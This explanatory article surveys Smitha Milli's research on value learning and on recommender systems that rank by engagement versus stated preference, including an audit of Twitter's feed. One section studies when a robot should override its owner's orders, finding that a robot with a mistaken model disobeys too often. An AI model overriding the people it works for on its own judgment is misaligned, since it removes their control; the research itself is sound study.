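# Smitha Milli on stated and revealed preferences as an alignment problem in recommender systems

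## Value learning and Milli's move to recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, and in what order. On social media, it produces the feed. Most of these systems work by predicting what each user will click, like or share. Smitha Milli, a computer scientist at Meta, studies how closely those predictions match what users want. She came to the subject from robotics, where researchers had already faced a version of the same problem. A machine can pursue a goal very effectively, but its designers often fail to specify the right goal. Getting AI systems to pursue what people want is called the alignment problem.

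Milli earned a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt were their doctoral advisers, according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Smitha Milli*. Milli interned at Twitter during the doctorate. They then held a postdoctoral position at Cornell Tech, where, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Smitha Milli*, they aimed to create algorithms that help people talk constructively across divides. Milli is now a research scientist in the AI & Society group at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

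### How a feed ranks posts

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what a person does, and stated preferences, which the person expresses directly, whether in a survey, a written request or a setting they change. Someone who opens every post about a celebrity feud but says in a survey that they want to see fewer such posts has revealed one preference and stated another.

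Platforms have far more evidence of the revealed kind. They log engagement, which covers any action a user takes on an item: a click, a like, a reply, a share, or time spent viewing. In engagement-based ranking, models estimate the probability that a user will take each of these actions on each candidate post. The system multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

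score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(click) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and nothing else counts. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.64 and ranks higher, whether the likely replies are thanks or insults.

The score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what its designers or users want. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give examples of engagement that does not reflect what users value. A user might reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They still treat engagement as some evidence of value, and regard a like as better evidence than a click. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*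 likewise acknowledges that high engagement sometimes means the system has shown the user something important, but judges engagement an inadequate goal.

This problem is called misspecification, which means an error in the objective itself or in the assumed link between a person's behaviour and what they want. One response is value learning, also called reward learning, in which the designer has the machine infer what a person wants from evidence such as choices, orders or ratings instead of specifying the objective by hand. Milli co-wrote three papers on this at Berkeley between 2017 and 2019. They consist of theorems and tests in very small artificial worlds, and none deals with recommender systems.

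### When a robot should disobey

A robot that always follows orders can do no better than the person who gives them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked when a robot would serve its owner better by working out what the owner wants and acting on that.

In their model, a human and a robot share one reward, a number that measures how well things go. Each action a has a list of features φ(a), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(a), where θ is how much the human cares about each feature. Only the human knows θ. In every round the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The human makes mistakes, and orders action a with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)/β). As β increases from near zero to very large values, the human goes from nearly always ordering the best action to ordering almost at random.

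The authors call the probability that the robot follows an order its obedience, and the extra reward it can expect over following the order its autonomy advantage. They proved that a robot acting on the average of its beliefs about θ never has a negative autonomy advantage, and that it behaves like a blindly obedient robot only if the human is perfectly rational. The robot can do better than the orders it receives because the human's mistakes vary from round to round while θ stays the same, so a long run of orders contains information that the latest order lacks. The worse the human's orders, the larger the eventual gain, but the robot learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence about θ.

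All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human, and the second half of the paper drops that assumption. A wrong β is fairly harmless for a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the θ that makes the observed orders most probable, because the error scales the whole estimate and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. For the theoretically optimal robot, a wrong β can change the ranking.

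Being wrong about what the human cares about is more serious. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot whose model included superfluous features erred towards obedience and still gained from its autonomy. A robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could end up worse than one that followed every order. If the human cares about something the robot cannot represent, the robot treats orders that serve it as mistakes and overrides them.

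They also found a partial check for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot should agree with almost any first order it receives, so the designer can make it obey for the first ten rounds and count how often an estimate based on a single order would have led to the same action. Frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, and the robot goes back to obeying. In simulation, this raised the reward when features were missing and did not lower it in the long run when none were. But no people took part, and the simulated human's errors are random. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors are not so simple.

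### A written objective as evidence

Like an order, the objective an engineer writes down is evidence about what the engineer wants, according to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, but she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava when it first encounters some.

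The remedy assumes that Alice chose her written reward because it produces good behaviour in the setting she had in mind. The probability that she writes a given reward is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the value, by her true standards, of the behaviour that reward would produce in the training setting. A high β means a competent designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards she may have meant from the one she wrote. Since the training setting contained no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava fits Alice's choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, though it is fairly sure about grass.

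Uncertainty about the reward does not make a robot more cautious if it maximizes the average over its beliefs, so the robot instead planned for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. The test environment was a grid world called Lavaland, where the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that treated the written reward as evidence entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took it literally, even in a version where they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers per square. Every method did considerably worse when the written reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava.

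This caution also makes a robot avoid good things its designer did not foresee, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. Their method also requires rewards to be simple weighted sums, and it treats a designer's errors as independent accidents, so it does not account for systematic bias. They left tests with human designers to later work.

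### Wrong assumptions about how people teach

Both 2017 papers need a model of how a person's actions relate to what they want. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined what happens when that model is wrong about whether the person is trying to teach. For example, a robot might watch someone walk to a goal and try to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person takes any good route, while a pedagogic person picks the route that teaches the robot most, and so would cross the grass on purpose if it were allowed. If the person keeps to the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is teaching concludes firmly that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is literal draws a weaker conclusion, because a literal person might have taken the pavement anyway.

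Milli and Dragan proved that one of the two possible mix-ups is never worse than the other. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff the two share. Then:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. So the pair does at least as well when the robot mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one as when it makes the opposite mistake.

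They then turned to data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people recruited online moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or dangerous, so a robot had eight possible rewards to choose between. Some participants only collected points. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. This was partly because 30% of the would-be teachers behaved more like the literal model. But simulating that mixture only lowered the teaching-based robot's accuracy to 90%, too small a drop to account for the result. Milli and Dragan attributed the rest to departures from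 the model that they could not identify.

An obvious fix is a model that predicts people's behaviour better. It did not help here, and Milli and Dragan give an example in which better prediction makes inference worse. There are two possible wants, A and B, and three actions. In the data, people who want A take action 1 twice and action 2 once; people who want B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A rival model gets B's frequencies the wrong way round, so it predicts behaviour less well. But under both models action 1 can only come from A and action 3 only from B, so all the difficulty lies in the three cases of action 2. The accurate model treats each as a toss-up and gives the right answers a joint probability of 1/8. The rival favours B by two to one and reaches 4/27, which is higher. (The printed proof has 8/81 for this last figure,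 apparently a slip in an exponent; the corrected sum is the one that supports the claim.)

The example is a little contrived. Both models treat A and B as equally common, although B is twice as common in the data, and the rival model's other error happens to cancel this one. Still, it shows that higher accuracy of one kind doesn't guarantee higher accuracy of the other. This matters for feeds because a platform can get better at predicting clicks without getting better at inferring what they mean.

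### From the robot to the feed

The parts of these models have rough counterparts in a recommender system.

| In the reward-learning papers | In a feed |
|---|---|
| The person who gives orders or demonstrations | The user |
| The orders and demonstrations | Clicks, likes, replies, viewing time |
| The reward the designer writes down | The weights on predicted engagements |
| The model linking a person's acts to their wants | The assumption that a click shows a want |
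| A feature missing from the robot's model | Something users care about that no logged action tracks |

Milli makes the general connection in their doctoral dissertation, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), but the specific pairings in the table are an interpretation of the papers. Milli traces their interest in learned objectives to 2016, when the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out how much AI research assumes a correct objective. The first two parts of the dissertation develop a single scheme for reward learning, which treats anything a person does, from correcting a robot to switching it off, as a roughly rational choice among options. Written rewards like those in Lavaland are one case. The third and longest part covers people whose behavior doesn't fit the scheme. It reworks the 2019 paper and ends with a chapter on recommender systems.

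Milli writes there that engagement signals "are only evidence of the true, underlying objective function". *Inverse Reward Design* proposed something very similar for written rewards. But Milli explains why the robot methods do not carry over directly. People use social media to gain followers, share information, make friends or make money, and nobody can say how replying to one conversation today affects any of those goals later. A model that assumes users choose rationally would be wrong in ways its designer could not list. Milli's alternative, the anchor-variable model, assumes rationality for only one strong signal, such as a click on "See less often", and uses that signal to interpret the others.

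Other evidence of the link is weaker. In July 2022 Milli gave a talk, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2022), at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science. The talk's page is labelled "recommender system alignment", but its abstract nearly repeats that of the Twitter paper and doesn't mention reward learning. A few months earlier Milli had given feedback on an article by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, which argues that we cannot learn what people want by watching their choices. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published a notice of the article under the title *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022).

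In the dissertation, Milli proved a similar result using a model of temptation by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Each item in the model has a value c, how much the person would want it on reflection, and a pull t, how much it tempts them. The person picks the item on the menu with the highest c + t. If someone picks cake over salad, cake might have c = 4 and t = 1 while salad has c = 1 and t = 2, or cake might have c = 1 and t = 4 while salad has c = 2 and t = 1. The totals are 5 and 3 either way, so the choice is the same, but in the second case the person would prefer the salad on reflection. Milli showed that for any set of observed choices, another set of preferences fits them equally well and ranks the items by c in exactly the opposite order, so collecting more clicks would not reveal which ranking is right.

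In the model, it does help to ask people, before temptation arises, which of two menus they would rather face. For n items, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n² log n, or n log n if an approximate answer is enough. As an example of acting at this earlier stage, Milli describes a social media user who blocks provocative accounts to avoid looking at them later. The result relies on the strong assumption that people correctly foresee their own temptations, and it is theoretical and has not been tested on users.

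Like Milli, Vendrov and Nixon treated feeds as an alignment problem. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they called recommender systems extremely addictive and blamed them for political radicalization, among other harms. A misspecified objective is a reason to look for harm, but showing harm takes separate evidence. In October 2021 they added that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

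The comparison with robots also fails in some important ways. In the obedience and teaching papers, the human and the robot share a payoff, and the proofs depend on this. A platform also has its own commercial interests. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, treats engagement as important for "key firm objectives" because it is associated with keeping subscribers. The study adds that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, so the company's interests overlap with its users' interests but may not coincide with them. Inverse reward design has the same problem, because it assumes that the designer chose the written reward to serve the true one. If a company sets its engagement weights partly for revenue, working backwards from them recovers the company's mixture of aims.

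The weights a platform chooses for its feed also affect millions of users, whereas the robot in each of the three papers has to learn what only one person wants. What one user enjoys may make the discussion worse for everyone else. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a synthesis of work from several disciplines, therefore discusses whether these systems fit the values of societies as well as individuals. The kind of reward learning Milli started with has no rule for weighing one person's wants against another's.

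## Theory: estimating what users value from what they do

Platform employees usually set the weights in an engagement score using experiments, user surveys and their own judgement. Milli has worked on two alternatives. One estimates how likely a user is to value an item, given everything they did with it, without using weights. The other is a method for calculating what the weights should be. Both need some evidence of value beyond ordinary clicks, and the quality of that evidence limits the quality of the results.

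### One trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues borrowed from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe, such as personality or political ideology. They treated value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. The platform has data only on what the user does. The designer chooses one behaviour as the anchor variable A and assumes in advance how it relates to value. On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on something they value, so P(V=1 | A=1) = 0. They wanted to estimate P(V=1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given all their behaviours, including the anchor.

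A small example shows how one button can give meaning to the other behaviours. Suppose users value half of all items, so P(V=1) = 0.5, and 2% of users press "See less often". All the presses come from the half who do not value the item, so 4% of that half press. Now take only the people who clicked on the item. If 1% of them press the button, a quarter of them must not value the item, because 4% of a quarter is 1%. So P(V=1 | click) = 0.75. In general:

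P(V=1 | behaviour) = 1 − P(V=0) × P(A=1 | behaviour) / P(A=1)

The formula works even if 96% of dissatisfied users never press the button, but it assumes that dissatisfied users who click press it as often as other dissatisfied users do. They may not, because people often click to find out what an item is and press the button once they know. If 3% of clickers press it, the formula gives 0.25, and a click misleadingly counts as evidence against value. If more than 4% do, the formula gives a negative number, which can't be a probability.

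The model therefore has to link clicking to the anchor. Suppose half of users value an item, and 60% of them click on it, as do 20% of those who do not value it. Then 40% of all users click, and a quarter of the clickers do not value the item, so P(V=1 | click) is again 0.75. If 3% of clickers press the button, all of them from that quarter, then 12% of the clickers who do not value the item press it. The model can use this 12% rate to interpret what people do after clicking. If 1.2% of those who click and reply also press the button, a tenth of them do not value the item, and P(V=1 | click and reply) = 0.90.

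Milli and colleagues draw these links as a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. They make three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else a user has done, the chance that they press the button depends on whether they value the item.
2. No other behaviour depends on the anchor. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
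3. Once someone has pressed the button, the behaviours that led up to it, such as a click, reveal nothing more about value.

The first assumption makes the equations solvable. For each combination of other behaviours, the two unknowns are the share of users who did those things and value the item, and the share who did them but do not value it. The designer observes how many of these users pressed the button and how many did not, also as shares. If the press rates for the two hidden groups are known and different, two linear equations determine the unknown shares. The second and third assumptions reduce what the designer must know to find those rates. When P(V=1 | A=1) is exactly 0, the third holds automatically, so the estimate depends entirely on the claim that nobody presses the button on an item they value.

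The designer still has to estimate the 20% and 60% click rates in the example. Milli and colleagues estimated such rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications chosen by its algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people clicked on 20% of the random notifications and 40% of the chosen ones, the rates would be 20% for unvalued items and 60% for valued ones. They call this a rough heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise the click rate without raising value. The warning applies most strongly to clicks. In the example, the 20% and 60% already imply P(V=1 | click) = 0.75 without any data from the button, so the anchor adds information only about the other behaviours.

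### The test on Twitter notifications

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data on notifications recommending tweets, covering millions of users. A user could click on a notification in a tab inside the app or open it from the phone's home screen, and then reply, retweet, watch a video or linger. For each action, the table gives the estimated probability that a user who takes it values the notification, under the full model and two simpler ones. Negative figures are a sign that a model's assumptions are wrong. The researchers reset them to 0 in their main results.

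| Action | Behaviours unrelated except through value | No link from clicking or opening to "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Click in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Click a link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
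| Linger over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The simplest model fails badly, giving a probability of −1.194 for a click. By the formula above, this means that clickers pressed "See less often" about 4.4 times as often as the average recipient. The second model includes the obvious dependencies, such as having to open a notification before replying, but most actions still count as evidence against value. Milli and colleagues found that, as in the worked example, users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification. Once they added that link to the model, every action except opting out raised the probability of value above the starting 0.5.

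The full model also captures interactions between behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. Spending a long time in the app gives a probability of 0.906 after opening a notification from the home screen, but only 0.641 after a click in the tab, presumably because the person was already using the app.

These numbers depend on the assumed 0.5, so they are not estimates of how many notifications people valued. Milli and her coauthors consider the assumption harmless because changing it mostly rescales the results. The order of the behaviours is more informative, but it is weak evidence that the model is right. They judged the model by whether the order looked reasonable, and they had already revised it when an earlier version looked unreasonable. There was a good independent reason for the revision, but this way of choosing a model made the final version likely to pass the test.

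This check can miss errors in the estimated value of replies. A reply counts for almost as much as a favourite, although some replies are angry. If people who reply in anger want to keep arguing, they may press "See less often" less than other dissatisfied users, and the model will wrongly treat this as evidence of satisfaction. The logs alone cannot show whether this happens. A survey could, but the paper reports no comparison with survey answers and no live trial of recommendations based on the estimate.

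A more recent system from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has had both kinds of test. Shao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, also treat satisfaction as hidden and behaviours as biased evidence of it, but they use no anchor. Their model gives each video a satisfaction score and a measure of uncertainty, which is high when signals such as watch time and likes rank the video differently. Training gives more weight to comparisons involving videos with high uncertainty. They report improvements in live tests and closer agreement with questionnaire answers, and Kuaishou has adopted the system. These results support the general approach of treating value as hidden, but they cannot show whether Milli's anchor works.

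### How much weight each behaviour deserves

Most platforms still use weighted sums, partly because staff can understand and adjust them. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, asked which weights serve users best. In their model, two producers each offer one item to a single user who would, on reflection, value one of the items more. The platform ranks the items by their engagement scores.

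Two properties of a behaviour matter to the user. Its value-faithfulness, VF, is how much more likely the behaviour is on the better item than on the worse one. Its variance, Var, is how much the platform's prediction would change if it had trained on a different sample of data, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours. If the prediction errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then:

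P(better item ranks first) = Φ( Σ wⱼVFⱼ / √(2 Σ wⱼ²Varⱼ) )

Here wⱼ is the weight on behaviour j, and Φ converts a lead measured in standard deviations into a probability. The authors proved that the best weights are proportional to VFⱼ / Varⱼ.

Suppose a survey signal has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, while a click signal has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 2 and 4, so the survey gets a weight of 1/3 and clicks get 2/3. With these weights, the better item ranks first about 86% of the time, compared with 81% using the survey alone and 74% using clicks alone. Weights proportional to faithfulness alone would give 83%.

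Even if a survey is a much better guide to what someone wants, the best ranking may put more weight on clicks. The best weights depend on how much data the platform has, and real platforms collect few survey answers. If more answers cut the survey's variance from 0.4 to 0.1, the weights would swap and the better item would rank first about 97% of the time.

The theorem covers a choice between two items. Milli and colleagues also simulated longer lists, where the aim was to rank valued items above unvalued ones. The theorem's weights came close to the best possible when all the valued items attracted the same expected engagement, but fell clearly short when some attracted more than others, as would happen on any real platform.

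### What producers do in response

Producers can also try to raise their scores, for example with misleading headlines. In the model, this takes effort, and behaviours that are harder to manipulate are called more strategy-robust. Both producers end up making the same effort, so the ranking and the best weights for the user stay the same. In the worked example, if both signals are equally hard to manipulate, each producer puts in effort equal to about a tenth of the value of first place and gains nothing.

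Producers therefore do best when they gain little from manipulation. Their welfare rises when behaviours are harder to manipulate or better reflect what users value, but more noise in the predictions can raise or lower it. When predictions are very noisy, the ranking is almost random, and when they are very precise, a little extra effort rarely changes the ranking, so producers have little reason to manipulate in either case.

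The finding that manipulation leaves users unharmed depends on manipulation never changing an item's value. Milli and colleagues point out that the finding would fail if effort improved items. It would presumably also fail if effort made items worse, and they cite evidence that this happens. In leaked Facebook documents, European political parties complained that a change to the ranking had pushed them towards more negative messages and more extreme policies.

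### The Facebook test

To try out the theorem, Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They measured value by counting a "love" reaction as 1 and each of the other five reactions as its correlation with "love". For 2017, they calculated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links with at least 100,000 views. They compared the theorem's weights with weights based on faithfulness alone and with Facebook's own formula, which gave each emoji reaction five times the weight of a like.

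The theorem's weights produced the most value by this measure. Their top links also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from better-quality websites, according to expert ratings. The value result shows that accounting for noise helps find links that get "love" and similar reactions, but Facebook never showed these rankings to users, and nobody asked users whether they valued the links. The misinformation and quality measures are more independent because neither uses reactions, but they assess the quality of the information rather than what users want.

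"Love" is also a doubtful standard for news. Someone may be very glad to have read about an earthquake and still respond with the sad face. Milli and colleagues call the choice illustrative, and suggest that a platform could measure faithfulness with surveys, by comparing how often people take an action on items they say they value and on items they say they do not. (The printed formula is apparently a slip, because it divides both counts by the same total. Suppose people click on 10 of 20 valued items and 16 of 80 unvalued ones. The comparison in the text gives 50% − 20% = 30 points, but the formula gives a negative number.)

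### Choosing and defending a notion of value

The two papers use "value" in three ways. In the Twitter test, value is defined through the "See less often" button. In the weights theorem, it is what the user would think of an item on reflection, and in the Facebook test it amounts to "love" reactions. A user could easily value an item in one of these senses and not in another.

Explicit feedback does not necessarily reveal reflective preferences. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) use a model of temptation much like the one in Milli's dissertation, and call an item's benefit to the person "enrichment". In their model, temptation also affects ratings, though less than it affects choices, so people may still give higher ratings to items that are more tempting but less enriching. Say a documentary scores 9 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a celebrity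 clip scores 3 and 8. If enrichment counts for 30% of a choice and 40% of a rating, and temptation for the rest, the person chooses the clip and also rates it higher, by 6.0 to 4.8.

Anwar and colleagues add that people may not watch something even if a platform recommends it for their benefit. One of them ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Their model fits services such as Netflix and YouTube better than social media feeds, where, they note, seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

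A deeper objection is that satisfying users' preferences may not justify a recommender system at all. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that researchers commonly defend these systems as making users better off by estimating and satisfying their preferences. In their view, the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They also doubt that recommender systems have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

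Their criticism is aimed at the whole field, and it applies less to the Twitter paper than to most because that paper never assumes that a choice reveals a preference. But an accurate estimate of what someone wants still wouldn't show that getting it is good for them. Milli and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the designer faces a moral choice about what to value and must then defend the resulting measure. They take five kinds of evidence for that defence from the American professional standards for educational and psychological tests.

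The first concerns content, or whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture a worthwhile notion of value. Clicks alone would not be rich enough. The second concerns people's reasons for acting. Twitter users sometimes favourited a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a favourite would have been a poor anchor. The third is internal structure, which the notification test examined. For the fourth, the designer compares the measure with outside information, such as what users say they value in surveys, and checks that it does not vary with an author's race or sex. The fifth is consequences. If more users complained or left after a platform adopted the measure, the designer would have reason to revise it.

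Some of this evidence, especially the consequences, bears on welfare, but none of it determines which notion of value a designer should choose. Under the framework, users also have no say in that choice beyond what they reveal by answering surveys, complaining or leaving.

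## An audit of Twitter: what the feed showed and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm from outside the company to measure how far a real feed departs from what its users want. They collected the tweets the algorithm chose for 806 American users and asked those users about the tweets. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The data come from February 2023, five months before Twitter became X.

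### Separating choice from impulse

Earlier studies had found that emotional and hostile tweets attract more engagement. But users choose whom to follow, and some may follow angry accounts because they like them. To separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices, researchers usually compare its picks with the reverse-chronological timeline, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Paul Bouchaud and colleagues made this comparison in an audit at about the same time and found more emotional content in the algorithm's picks.

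Milli and colleagues argue that this comparison can't show whether the algorithm gives users what they want or exploits their impulses. Someone who follows a senator gets both policy announcements and insults, and can't ask for only one. If that person would prefer the insults, an algorithm that selects those tweets is giving them what they would have chosen. To tell which is happening, researchers have to ask users about individual tweets.

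Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-based timeline while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the reverse-chronological timeline. They left out advertisements and private tweets. A survey then showed the participant both sets, mixed in random order.

For every tweet, participants answered yes, indifferent or no when asked if they wanted to be shown tweets like it. They also rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the left or the right, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side. Participants could take part up to four times, producing 1,730 usable surveys. Because readers may misjudge an author's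 anger or politics, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and got similar results.

### What the algorithm amplified

The researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), based on how much reverse-chronological timelines differ from one user to another. Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger (+0.47 SD), were more partisan (+0.24 SD) and showed more animosity towards their authors' political opponents (+0.24 SD). They made readers feel worse about the opposing political side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (+0.08 SD). The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions measured, including both happiness and anger.

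The supplement to the preprint of the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), reports these effects as percentages. Readers saw at least slight anger in 26% of tweets in the engagement timeline and 18% in the reverse-chronological one. Among political tweets, 44% in the engagement timeline contained out-group animosity, compared with 37% in the reverse-chronological one.

Some of the differences between the timelines may have little to do with predicting engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement timelines, or roughly 8% of the total, and 151 times in the reverse-chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The reverse-chronological baseline is also skewed, because showing the newest tweets favours accounts that post constantly. Reuters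 appeared 532 times in those timelines and 14 times in the engagement ones. Part of the difference in anger may therefore be due to the reverse-chronological timelines containing more news headlines.

### Whether users wanted it

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the reverse-chronological timeline (+0.06 SD). They wanted 65% of the algorithm's tweets and 63% of the chronological ones, and did not want 13% of each. But they rated the political tweets the algorithm chose lower than the chronological ones (−0.18 SD), and did not want 22% of them, compared with 16% of the political tweets in the chronological timeline.

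Users wanted most of the tweets the algorithm picked, and a slightly larger share than they wanted of the tweets they would have seen without it. This contradicts the broad claim that an engagement-based feed shows people what they do not want. The audit supports a narrower claim, that users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen without it. The two timelines contained similar numbers of political tweets and the same share of unwanted tweets overall, so the algorithm must have done better than the baseline on non-political tweets.

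Even that result has more than one possible explanation. Users may have disliked the extra anger. But left-leaning users made up 77% of the sample, and the algorithm also raised the right-leaning share of the political tweets they saw from 8% to 16%. Some of them may have rejected tweets because they came from the other side.

Milli and colleagues also note that users in the audit barely preferred the algorithm's tweets, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. This gap is suggestive, but nobody knows how large a rise in ratings the extra time should have produced.

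### Ranking by what users said

In an analysis they had not registered in advance, the researchers built two alternative timelines from the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. For the stated-preference timeline, they scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. They built the second timeline the same way, but first subtracted half a point from any tweet with out-group animosity. Adjacent answers are a full point apart, so the penalty only affects the order of tweets that the user rated equally.

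The table compares each timeline with the reverse-chronological one, in SD.

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Feelings about own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
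| Feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The last row is necessarily high because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets. The stated-preference timeline contained far less anger and hostility than the engagement timeline, but slightly more than a timeline of the newest tweets.

The reduction came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets in the stated-preference timeline and 34% in the engagement timeline. Of the three timelines, the stated-preference one had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers found no significant difference between it and the engagement timeline in how readers felt about either side. Giving people what they ask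 for could therefore leave them with a calmer feed that agrees with them more.

The hostility penalty halved the share of political tweets that attacked the other side, to 17%, without increasing the share from the reader's own side. It did not make the feed match stated preferences any less well, because so many tweets were tied. The average user said yes to roughly eleven tweets, and only ten were needed. A platform that predicts users' answers as precise probabilities would rarely have exact ties, so it would have to decide how far to depart from users' stated preferences to reduce hostility.

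The small pool of tweets limits both results. The algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, and Milli and colleagues note that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were more to choose from. The audit also covers a single moment, and the algorithm had already shaped the reverse-chronological timeline by influencing whom people follow and what they write over time. The changes in feeling are reactions to individual tweets, and a field experiment on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect on polarization. The participants were paid online workers willing to install an extension. They were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

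### Why Facebook looked different

On Facebook, stated preferences pointed the other way. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that people favour their own group more when they act quickly than when they think, so an algorithm that learns from quick clicks picks up a bias its users do not endorse. In their model, the chance of a click depends on how much the user would enjoy the post, u, reduced by a bias b if an out-group member wrote it:

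P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b)))

b does not apply to posts from the user's own group. Suppose a user would equally enjoy two posts, one from their own group and one from the out-group, with u = 2 for both. They click on the own-group post 88% of the time. They click on the out-group post 86% of the time when they choose carefully (b = 0.1), but 73% of the time when they scroll quickly (b = 0.5). An algorithm trained on the quick clicks would rank the out-group post well below the own-group post, even though the user would enjoy both equally.

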